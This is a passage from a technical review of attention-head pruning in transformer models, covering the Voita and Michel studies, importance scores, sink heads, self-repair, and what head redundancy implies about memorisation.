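The weight λ sets the penalty for each open head. Roughly, a head stays open if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than λ, so a higher λ leaves fewer heads. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly always open or nearly always closed, so the researchers could keep the open heads and drop the others.

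The penalty weight λ gives only rough control over how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, tried the same method and found that raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. A higher λ sometimes left more heads.

### The encoder kept training

Voita and colleagues began pruning with a fully trained model. In the encoder experiments, they froze the decoder's weights so that the decoder could not compensate for the lost heads. They continued training the encoder's weights together with the gates.

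As heads closed, the surviving heads could change what they attended to, and the encoder's feed-forward layers could adjust to the new inputs. The experiment therefore measures how many heads an encoder needs once it has had time to reorganise. This number is probably smaller than the number of original heads that contributed nothing.

MT Weekly's commentary *Analyzing Self Attention* (2019) predicted that removing even one head without further training would break the model immediately, because the rest of the network would have adapted even to a head that produced only noise. Michel and colleagues tested this the same year by removing heads without retraining. Later studies, including *Causal Head Gating* (2025) and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), fitted gates to models with frozen weights. The latter uses them to study verbatim recall.

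Retraining makes a difference. Li and colleagues compared methods that remove heads during training with methods that remove them afterwards, on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The methods that remove heads during training scored better at almost every number of heads.

### How few heads the encoder needed

On WMT English-Russian, an encoder with 10 of its 48 heads left scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On the subtitles, where sentences average 8 tokens instead of 24, the encoder lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads left. At least two of its six layers then had no attention heads, so each token passed through those layers using only the residual stream and the feed-forward layer.

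Pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last. With 17 heads left, the subtitles encoder still had heads for every role. As more heads were removed, some of those remaining gained additional roles. Positional heads, for instance, began to track grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues take the order of removal as direct confirmation that specialised heads matter most. The roles seem to matter, but if they can move from one head to another during retraining, the particular heads that first had them matter less.

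They then put gates on all 144 heads in the model. The number of encoder self-attention heads fell first, and encoder-decoder heads, the decoder's only link to the source sentence, lasted longest. Decoder self-attention heads lasted nearly as long as encoder-decoder heads on WMT, but only slightly longer than encoder self-attention heads on the shorter subtitle sentences. Within the decoder, the remaining self-attention heads were mostly in the lower layers and the remaining encoder-decoder heads mostly in the higher ones.

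The order in which types of attention disappear depends partly on the pruning method. Li and colleagues also saw encoder self-attention go first, and their 72-head translation model had no encoder self-attention heads left once fewer than 16 heads remained. Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, removed the least confident heads early in training and got a different order. Their Turkish-English model kept 40 of 144 heads with an average change of −0.1 BLEU. Of those 40, 23 were in encoder self-attention, 10 in encoder-decoder attention and 7 in decoder self-attention.

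The choice of heads may not matter much either, as long as plenty remain. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (*On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, 2020) trained the same kind of model on the same amount of WMT English-Russian data, removed heads at random, and then trained the model for another 30 passes through the data. Removing 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by 0.15, compared with 0.24 when the same share was pruned using the gates of Voita and colleagues. Removing heads from the layers that the earlier study had marked as important was no worse than removing them from the other layers. With half the heads gone, it was slightly better, at 29.35 BLEU against 29.01.

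When more heads are removed, choosing which ones to remove seems to help. When Budhraja and colleagues cut the model to 26 randomly chosen heads, it lost between 1.26 and 2.14 BLEU, depending on how they divided the heads among the three types of attention. Pruning to 26 heads with the gates lost 0.70 BLEU. Part of the difference may come from removing heads gradually instead of all at once.

A simplified mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) behaves similarly. It needs roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data, and any extra heads can be removed with little loss.

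Behnke and Heafield tried to repeat the pruning and failed. They ran the original code on English-German and lost 2.0 BLEU with 53% of heads removed and 4.3 with 67% removed. Tuning the pruned models for as long as they had trained the full one did not help, nor did other learning rates. Their own method and random removal both cut more than half the heads with little loss of quality, so the finding that translation models have many spare heads looks sound, but the gate method appears unreliable.

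All these scores measure translation quality on text outside the training set. A head that only helped the model reproduce its training sentences would count as redundant, so the results don't show how much the removed heads had memorised.

### Pruned models and models trained from scratch

Voita and colleagues tested whether a translation model could be trained with so few heads from the start. For each pruned model, they trained another normally from random initial weights, with the same number of heads in each layer. The full models scored 29.6 on WMT and 32.4 on the subtitles.

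| Data | Heads left: encoder / decoder / encoder-decoder | Total of 144 | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| WMT | 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |
| OpenSubtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 | 0.01 |
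| OpenSubtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 | 0.25 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 | 0.43 |

This part of the study best supports the argument about attention patterns. The pruned model scored 28.90 with 26 heads, while an identical network trained in the ordinary way reached only 28.41, so better weights existed that ordinary training did not find. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

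The weak gradients of diffuse attention, described earlier, may explain this. A model with 144 heads is more likely to have one that starts close to a useful pattern, where the gradient is stronger. Pruning can then remove the others. Behnke and Heafield make a similar point by comparing initial weights to lottery tickets, of which a larger network has more. *Multi-head or Single-head?* (2021) also suggests that the main advantage of several heads is more stable training.

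The gap is small, however. Compared with the full WMT model, the 26-head model lost 0.70 BLEU when pruned and 1.19 when trained from scratch, so the training route accounts for about two fifths of the larger loss. The model trained from scratch still kept 96% of the full score with 18% of the heads. Budhraja and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.2 BLEU between different random selections of heads, so the gaps of 0.01 and 0.15 could be due to chance. The larger gaps are probably real, especially as the pruned model scored higher in all seven comparisons.

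Behnke and Heafield also trained large English-German models with fewer heads of the same size. Reducing the heads per layer from 16 to 8 raised the average score from 30.1 to 30.4, and reducing them to 2 lowered it to 29.5. If useful patterns were very hard to find, the score should have fallen further with an eighth of the heads.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The pruned models had trained for longer, since pruning began only after normal training had finished. They also started from the full model's remaining weights, including its feed-forward layers, so their advantage did not necessarily come from the attention patterns.

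A second experiment by Behnke and Heafield addresses most of the first problem. After choosing which heads to remove from a small English-German model, they reset the remaining weights to their values after 25,000 training updates and finished training from there. With 75% of the encoder heads removed, the model scored 37.0 on average, compared with 36.6 for the same network trained from fresh random weights and 37.2 for the full model. Across six levels of pruning, the reset network beat the randomly initialised one by 0.2 to 0.4. Starting from partly trained weights therefore helps, but again the feed-forward layers kept their earlier training too.

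Another test is to give the model useful patterns and see whether they help. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns, such as "previous token" and "next token". Training still adjusted those heads' values, and the eighth head was an ordinary learned one. With 2.9 million English-German sentence pairs, the model with fixed patterns scored 24.63 and the model with eight learned heads scored 25.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model with one learned head per layer and no fixed heads scored 23.87.

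With 133,000 Vietnamese-English pairs, the fixed patterns raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16. Raganato and colleagues had expected this because such patterns may be hard to learn from little data. Another possible explanation is that learned patterns overfit a small training set, which fixed patterns can't do. Such overfitting would count against the idea that attention is poorly suited to memorising. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A few million sentence pairs were enough for ordinary training to catch up.

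Even if we accept the from-scratch gap, it is a difference between two ways of training the same network, and the feed-forward layers are complete in both cases. To show that attention is harder to learn than the feed-forward layers, one would have to shrink those layers in the same way, retrain them from scratch and find a smaller gap. Voita and colleagues did not do this. They note that their result agrees with earlier work on pruning other kinds of network.

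Studies of pruning whole groups of weights from neural networks disagree on whether fine-tuning a pruned network works better than training the smaller network from scratch. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that training from scratch did as well or better. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found the opposite for convolutional image networks after choosing a better learning rate for fine-tuning. Pruned networks can therefore beat freshly trained ones even when there are no attention patterns to find, and the size of the advantage depends on training details unrelated to attention.

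## The Michel study of removing heads without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took fully trained models, set the output of chosen heads to zero and ran the test again with every other weight unchanged. The rest of the network therefore could not adjust to the missing heads, as it could in the experiments of Voita and colleagues, who kept training the encoder while removing its heads.

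The first model in the Michel study is the large version of the original transformer, which translates English into French. It has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 16 heads in each attention layer. Encoder self-attention, encoder-decoder attention and decoder self-attention therefore have 96 heads each, or 288 in all. With all its heads, the model scored 36.05 BLEU on newstest2013, a test set of news sentences.

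The second model is BERT, a transformer encoder that learns from ordinary text by filling in hidden words. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. Michel and colleagues trained it further on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They then measured its accuracy on new pairs.

The mask variable $\xi_h$ multiplies the output of head h, like the gates of Voita and colleagues, but Michel and colleagues set it to 0 or 1 by hand.

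### Masking one head at a time

Masking a single encoder head significantly changed the translation model's BLEU score for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. At the significance threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 tests would be expected to pass by chance. Masking most BERT heads one at a time also made little difference. MT Weekly's prediction that losing one head would break a model without further training was therefore wrong.

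Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model", and their figures show that the qualification matters. Removing one encoder self-attention head at a time raised BLEU in 71 of 96 cases, mostly by a few hundredths of a point. But the effects are not additive. Removing 80% of these heads together lowered BLEU to about 30, even though the 96 individual changes add up to a gain of 2.56.

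Michel and colleagues repeated the single removals on different kinds of text to see whether the same heads mattered. They used Reddit comments for the translator and a second MultiNLI set, drawn from other sources, for BERT. The effects of removing each head on the original and new test sets had a correlation of 0.56 for the translator and 0.68 for BERT. Michel and colleagues take this as a sign that the most important heads are important everywhere. But a correlation of 0.56 is moderate, and means that a head's effect on one test set accounts for about 31% of the variation in its effect on the other. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some may come from heads that matter for only one kind of text.

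### Keeping one head in a layer

Next they removed all but the best head in one layer, leaving the other layers complete. In 14 of the translator's 18 attention layers, this changed BLEU by no more than 0.24 points. In the last encoder-decoder layer, it lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. The decoder draws on the source sentence for the last time in that layer, and no single head there could replace all 16. In BERT the largest loss was 0.96 percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

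In comments on NeurIPS's review page for *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a reviewer found this result disappointing because the researchers had picked the best head by looking at the test set and had reduced only one layer at a time.

Picking the best head by its test-set score exaggerates how good that head is, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose 16 heads are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 BLEU. The top-scoring head will then look about 0.18 points better than it is, and most of the reported changes are that small.

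Michel et al. kept the heads that had done best on newstest2013 and tested them on newstest2014. The table gives the change in BLEU on each test set.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention, 2013 / 2014 | Encoder-decoder attention, 2013 / 2014 | Decoder self-attention, 2013 / 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | 0.24 / 0.02 | −0.03 / 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.12 / −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 / −0.45 | 0.05 / −0.42 | 0.18 / 0.00 |
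| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | −0.24 / −0.60 | 0.17 / −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.02 / −0.32 | −1.55 / −2.75 | −0.04 / −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | −13.56 / −18.89 | 0.24 / −0.03 |

On the 2013 data, nine layers seemed to do better with one head than with 16. On the 2014 data, only three did, by at most 0.09 points, and 16 of the 18 figures were worse than on the 2013 data. The change from keeping one head was not statistically significant in half of the translator's layers. For BERT, the researchers chose the heads using 5,000 training examples, and the change was not significant in any layer.

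The reviewer called these checks "very comforting" and adjusted the paper's score. The checks address only the complaint about choosing heads on the test set. Addressing the complaint about reducing one layer at a time requires removing heads across the whole model.

### An importance score for each head

There are far too many combinations of 288 heads to test them all, so Michel and colleagues needed an order in which to remove them. They ranked heads by how sensitive the model's error is to the mask variable:

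$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here L(x) is the loss, or error, on example x, and the average runs over many examples.

The formula approximates what happens when a head disappears. Removing it moves $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0. If the loss changed along a straight line over that distance, the slope at the starting point would be enough to predict the result:

$$L(x;\,\xi_h=0) - L(x;\,\xi_h=1) \;\approx\; -\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

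The masked head contributes $\xi_h A_h(x)$ to its layer, where $A_h(x)$ is its normal output. By the chain rule, the slope is therefore the dot product of that output and the gradient on it:

$$\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = A_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}$$

Training already computes both quantities, so one forward and one backward pass per example give the slopes for every head. Measuring the true changes in the translator would take 289 forward passes per example, one with each head removed and one with the full model. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues had derived the same score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) to decide which parts of an image network to remove.

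This example uses three invented heads. On the first sentence, head A outputs (2, 1) and the gradient on that output is (0.3, −0.1). The slope is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so removing A should lower the loss on that sentence by about 0.5. The table gives slopes for all three heads on four sentences.

| Head | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Plain average | Average of absolute values |
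|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.10 |

A plain average would rank head A first for removal, although A affects every sentence more than B does. Averaging absolute values ranks A as the most important of the three. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take absolute values, because otherwise large positive and negative effects cancel out.

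In a fully trained model, the cancellation affects every head. Multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by $\xi_h$, and training has already adjusted those weights. At a minimum of the training loss, small changes to them make no difference on average, so the plain average of the slopes is zero for every head and cannot rank the heads. Molchanov and colleagues point out that the slopes still vary from example to example. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8σ. The score then measures how strongly a head affects individual predictions, whether or not it helps overall.

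The last step adjusts for differences between layers by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. If A, B and C made up a layer, the divisor would be 0.47 and their final scores would be 0.95, 0.21 and 0.21. The squared final scores in every layer add up to 1, even in a layer that barely affects the output, so comparisons between heads in different layers are rough.

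B and C have the same average, although B helps a little with every sentence and C helps a lot with one sentence and not at all with the other three. If C were needed in only one sentence out of a thousand, its average would fall to 0.0004.

### Removing heads from the whole model

Michel and colleagues used this ranking to remove heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, about 58 heads in each, without a noticeable loss in performance. Performance dropped sharply beyond these points.

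BERT could lose more of its heads on other tasks. It could lose about half when judging whether sentences were grammatical or whether two sentences were paraphrases, and up to 60% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

Removing heads in the order given by the single-head tests worked less well than using the estimated importance scores, even though the single-head tests measure the actual change in the final score. A likely reason is that most of those changes were so small that their ranking was largely noise.

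When Michel and colleagues pruned one type of attention at a time, the encoder-decoder heads mattered most, as in the Voita study. Translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of those heads were removed. The model still scored about 30 BLEU with 80% of the heads removed from either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention.

Comparing this result with Voita and colleagues' gives a rough idea of how much retraining helps. They removed 79% of their encoder heads with retraining and lost 0.15 BLEU. Michel and colleagues removed a similar share without retraining and lost about six points. The models and languages differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

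However, masking heads in a trained model and leaving the other weights unchanged has the advantage of testing the heads that training produced. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that if heads change a great deal during pruning, the remaining heads no longer correspond one to one with the original heads.

Removing half of BERT's heads also let it process up to 17.5% more examples per second when it handled 16 or 64 at once, but only 2% or 3% more when it handled one or four. On MultiNLI, BERT could lose only 40% of its heads without harm, so getting the full speed gain means losing some accuracy.

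### When spare heads appear during training

Michel and colleagues then examined when during training some heads become dispensable. They trained a smaller German-English translator with eight heads per layer and repeated the pruning after successive epochs, or passes through the training data.

In the first two epochs, the score fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of which ones. From about the tenth epoch, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. In a later blog post, *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* (2020), Michel dates the first signs of this change to the third epoch.

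"Dispensable" has a looser meaning here than in the other experiments. The full model reached 34.9 BLEU by epoch 40, so keeping 85% to 90% of that means losing 3.5 to 5.2 points.

This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the spare heads never began to contribute. If that were so, the model should have been able to do without them from the beginning, but early on it depended on all its heads about equally. The experiment did not follow individual heads, so it cannot show whether the spare heads stopped contributing or other heads came to contribute more.

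### Most heads singly, fewer together

Later papers often conflate the results of removing single heads with those of removing many heads at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits Michel and colleagues with showing that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, but that figure does not appear in their paper. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) cites the Michel paper among the evidence that most transformer heads can be removed without significant loss.

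Most heads can be removed one at a time, with the rest left in place, but the share that can be removed together is 20% in the translator and 40% to 60% in BERT, depending on the task. Michel and colleagues warn that, in general, most heads must stay to keep performance from collapsing. The blog post concludes that "in general, multiple heads are better than one".

Michel and colleagues found that a model can usually do without any one head as long as it keeps most of the others. They did not find that nine heads out of ten do nothing. The difference matters for the argument about memorisation, because nine useless heads out of ten would suggest that training had failed to find a use for most of the model's attention.

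### What a redundant head may have been doing

A head whose removal leaves the test score unchanged could be in any of these situations:

- It learned nothing useful.
- It duplicates another head.
- Later parts of the model make up for its absence.
- It serves inputs that the test set lacks or hardly contains.

Redundant heads would support the claim that attention patterns are hard to learn only if those heads had learned nothing, and that can't be true of them all. If heads do nothing, removing them together is as harmless as removing them one at a time. In the translation model's encoder, 92 of the 96 heads could be removed one at a time without a significant loss, yet removing 80% of the heads together lowered the model's score by about six points. Many of those 92 must therefore have been contributing something that removing one head didn't reveal, either because the heads overlapped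 with one another or because each had an effect too small to detect.

Prasanna and colleagues offer more direct evidence from BERT. They pruned it for nine language tasks, then built networks from the parts pruning had removed, adding a random sample of the parts it had kept to reach the right size. After they restored the original weights and trained these networks on each task, the average score was 0.67 out of a perfect 1. A randomly pruned BERT that started from random weights averaged 0.52, so the removed parts had evidently learned something from BERT's original training. However, the networks built from those parts included feed-forward layers as well as heads, so the result doesn't isolate what the heads had learned.

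It is also plausible that some heads duplicate others. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that heads in the same layer often behave alike. Prasanna and colleagues found that the set of surviving heads varied a good deal when they repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting weights for the final task layer. At any stage, most heads had similarly low importance scores, and removing any one of them would have worked about equally well.

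Other parts of a model can compensate for a removed head and hide its contribution, even when no other head does the same job. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word. If removing it lowers the model's margin for that word by only 0.2, other components must have made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same behaviour in whole layers, where removing one attention layer made another increase its effect.

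Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this can happen without a backup component switching on. In the intact model, some components already oppose a head's signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the head also removes this opposition, so the output changes by less than the head's own contribution. They examined the heads in the language model GPT-2 Small that pick out the right name in sentences about two people. Of the ten heads they could test, seven responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it. Nobody has established how much this happened in the two 2019 models, but it would make their heads look less useful than they were.

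### Rare inputs and memorised examples

For memorisation, the most important possibility is that a head is needed for inputs missing from the test. Clark and colleagues describe a BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs. It finds the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a rule that always picks the same relative position. For words that aren't nouns, it mostly attends to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Attention to that token barely changes the output, so the head is effectively switched off. A head that handles a rarer pattern could be inactive for nearly a whole test set.

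Like the Voita study, the Michel study scored its models on new sentences, so removing a head that stored thousands of training examples could leave BLEU unchanged. Removing it might even raise BLEU if the stored examples interfered with translating new sentences. The four significant gains from removing encoder heads would fit that explanation, but nothing in the study favours it over others.

The importance score can miss heads that store training examples, even though Michel and colleagues computed it for BERT on training data. The score depends on the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero on examples the model has learned well.

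Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens and has memorised the answer. Before the softmax, the right token leads by 6. One head supplies 8 of that lead, so without the head the right token would trail by 2. The true losses and the estimated change are

$$\text{with the head: } \ln(1+e^{-6}) \approx 0.0025 \qquad \text{without it: } \ln(1+e^{2}) \approx 2.13$$

$$\text{estimated change: } \frac{8}{1+e^{6}} \approx 0.02$$

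Removing the head erases the memory and raises the loss by about 2.12, over a hundred times the estimate. Pruning heads in order of such scores could remove this head early, and a test on new sentences would not show the mistake.

Pruning an image network can change its predictions for individual pictures while barely affecting its average accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but the most common prediction across the 30 networks changed for 1,819 test pictures, about 3.6% of the total. In 68 classes, the change in accuracy was out of line with the overall change.

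The pictures most affected by pruning tended to be unusual or ambiguous. Human judges thought the label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other pictures. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that pruned medical-image models generally lose accuracy on rare diseases earlier and more severely than on common ones, whichever pruning method the researchers used.

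Both studies removed individual weights rather than attention heads and tested the networks on new pictures, so neither measured recall of training data. But a model is most likely to have to memorise unusual examples. If pruning harms those first, a steady BLEU score is weak evidence that the model has kept everything it memorised.

### The missing comparison with feed-forward layers

Neither of the 2019 studies removed feed-forward units. The reviewer who objected to the choice of heads also wanted a comparison between pruning heads and pruning a network's individual units. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether redundancy is particular to attention or common to large networks.

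Prasanna and colleagues supplied part of that comparison by extending the importance score to BERT's feed-forward layers. They pruned each model while it kept at least 90% of its unpruned performance, a more lenient standard than "no noticeable loss". 22% of the heads remained when they removed only heads, compared with half of the feed-forward layers when they removed only those.

A feed-forward layer is much larger than a head, so that count makes attention look more dispensable than a count of weights would. In a block of width d, removing 78% of the heads deletes on average about $3.1d^2$ of the $4d^2$ attention weights, while removing half the feed-forward layers deletes on average $4d^2$ of the $8d^2$ feed-forward weights. BERT could therefore spare at least as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. When Prasanna and colleagues instead removed the individual weights closest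 to zero across the whole network, every part lost about half of its weights.

The comparison is rough, because removing a whole feed-forward layer is cruder than removing one of 12 heads, and the tasks again tested new examples. Still, if the fact that heads can be removed with little loss is evidence that attention memorises little, the same reasoning applies to BERT's feed-forward layers.

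## Whether heads are still redundant in large language models

The two models in the Michel study had 288 and 144 heads. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small modern language model, has 1,152. Experiments from 2026 show that decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right, can also lose many heads with little effect on multiple-choice tests, though some other abilities decline much more. Removing attention layers also seems to do less harm than removing feed-forward layers, but in models with smaller attention layers, much of that difference disappears when the comparison is between equal numbers of weights.

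### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads do almost nothing on most text. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In language models it usually attends to the first token, which is often a special marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes such heads as "dumping grounds" for surplus attention. The BERT head that attends to a separator when there is no relevant verb does much the same.

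In a left-to-right model the opening marker has nothing before it to draw on, so its value vector is the same in every text. Write β for the weight a head gives the marker, $v_0$ for the marker's value and $\bar v$ for the weighted average value of the other tokens. The head then passes on

$$o = \beta\, v_0 + (1-\beta)\,\bar v$$

In a head with β = 0.95, only 5% of the mixture depends on the text's content. *ShishuLM* (2025), a design for language models with fewer attention layers, treats such a head as a pass-through.

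Heads would not need a sink if all their weights could be close to zero. Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to allow this by adding a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

If a head scores each of 100 tokens at −10, the ordinary softmax still gives each one a weight of 0.01. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the hundred weights add up to about 0.0045, so the head contributes almost nothing. Sok and colleagues have not tested whether the redundancy would disappear in such a model or move elsewhere.

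Sinks partly fit the argument that attention patterns are hard to learn. By the gradient formula given earlier, a token with little attention gets a weak gradient. If a head gives the first token 99% of its attention and spreads the rest over 99 others, a useful token among them gets a score gradient of about 0.0001, a hundred times weaker than under uniform attention. A head could plausibly get stuck in this pattern. But it may also, like the BERT head, be idle only when the input lacks the words it responds to.

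### Removing sink heads from Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Sok and colleagues ran several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and measured how much attention each head gave the first token. For a text of T tokens, the sink score of head h is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha^{h}_{t,0}$$

They first masked heads one at a time. Masking a high-scoring head left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged in all three models they tested this way. Masking low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most visibly in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads. High-scoring heads were mostly in the deeper layers. Llama-3.1-8B also had some in its early layers, where masking heads occasionally lowered accuracy.

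They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving the first and last blocks intact. They removed each head by setting its slice of the output weights to zero, without retraining or rescaling afterwards. The table gives scores in per cent, before and after removing one head in eight. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks and TriviaQA of general-knowledge questions.

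| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | not reported | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

The 2019 finding holds on multiple-choice questions. With a quarter of their heads removed, Gemma-3-4B averaged 62.4%, Gemma-3-12B 69.4% (down from 71.6%), Llama 63.1% and Qwen 60.2%.

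The collapse of Qwen3-4B in mathematics shows that heads that look redundant on one test can matter a great deal on another. A multiple-choice question needs one good prediction, while a worked solution needs a long run of them, so small errors can build up. Some heads may also be idle on MMLU questions, where Sok and colleagues measured the scores, but active in arithmetic. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

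The choice of which heads to remove also matters here. Sok and colleagues compared their ranking with two others, one based on the size of a head's weights and one that also considers how active its inputs are. With the same share of heads removed, Qwen3-4B scored 1.7% on GSM8K under the weights-only ranking and 18.8% under the ranking that also considers inputs.

They suspect that heads attending only to the current token are also redundant, because these heads bring in no information from other tokens. That seems hasty, since such a head can still store associations in its value and output weights, as the heads in *Birth of a Transformer* did before their attention patterns had sharpened.

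Another test of redundancy is how well a head's output can be predicted without attention. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trained linear predictors to estimate attention outputs in two GPT-2 models from each token's vector before attention. It rated 34% of heads as highly redundant, meaning that the prediction error was less than a fifth of the output's length, and 25% as retrieving something new. However, later layers may still depend on a predictable output, and masking the head removes that output without substituting the prediction.

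### Heads that cover for one another

A head may also be removable because another does the same job. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, tried to find such groups and keep one head from each. They worked with BERT, so their results are a refinement of the Michel study rather than a test of decoder-only models. The method has four steps:

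1. Resize each head's attention patterns to a common grid, and record the mean and variance of every cell for each class of answer.
2. For every pair of classes, measure how much the head's attention differs between them. These differences make up the head's profile.
3. Group heads with similar profiles, choosing the number of groups at the point where more groups would add little separation.
4. Keep the head in each group with the highest gradient-based importance score, the measure Michel and colleagues used, and then train the smaller model for three more passes through the data.

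On MultiNLI, BERT-base scored 84.2% with all its heads, 83.0% with 47% of them and 81.8% with 19%. The larger BERT scored 86.5% with all its heads and 84.0% with 15%. The extra training is a good part of the reason accuracy fell so little. Two rival methods that skipped it scored 63.5% and 72.5% when they also kept 19% of BERT-base's heads.

The strongest sign that heads are interchangeable comes from a comparison with the pruning method of Li and colleagues. In one run on the task of rating film reviews from one to five, each method kept 69 of BERT-base's 144 heads. The two sets shared 36 heads, when two random sets of that size would share about 33. With 69 heads kept, the two methods' accuracy over ten runs averaged 52.7% and 51.0%, compared with 53.6% for the full model. When each method kept only 26 heads, the sets shared 11, compared with about five expected by chance. Very different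 sets of heads can therefore give nearly the same accuracy, at least after retraining.

However, the profiles describe only which tokens a head attends to, so the method would treat two heads with the same attention pattern as duplicates even if they copy different information.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can compensate for a masked head, which researchers call self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured a clear case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In GPT-2 Small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Knocking out all three lowered the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead.

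*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traces part of the compensation to the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before the model scores the vocabulary. Suppose the right word leads by 4.5, one head supplies 0.5 of that lead, and removing the head shortens the stream from length 10 to 9. Layer norm then magnifies the remaining lead of 4 by 10/9, to about 4.44, so removing the head lowers the lead by only about 0.06 instead of 0.5.

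Masking a sink head barely changes the test score because the head contributed almost nothing. Masking a self-repaired head also barely changes the score, but in that case the model can replace what the head contributed. Measuring a head's direct contribution to the output, as well as the effect of masking it, helps to distinguish the two cases.

### Removing whole attention layers

Recent comparisons between attention and feed-forward layers mostly remove entire layers. The method comes from He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*. They compared each token's vector before a layer, X, with the vector after the layer had added its output, Y, and removed the layers with the lowest importance:

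$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

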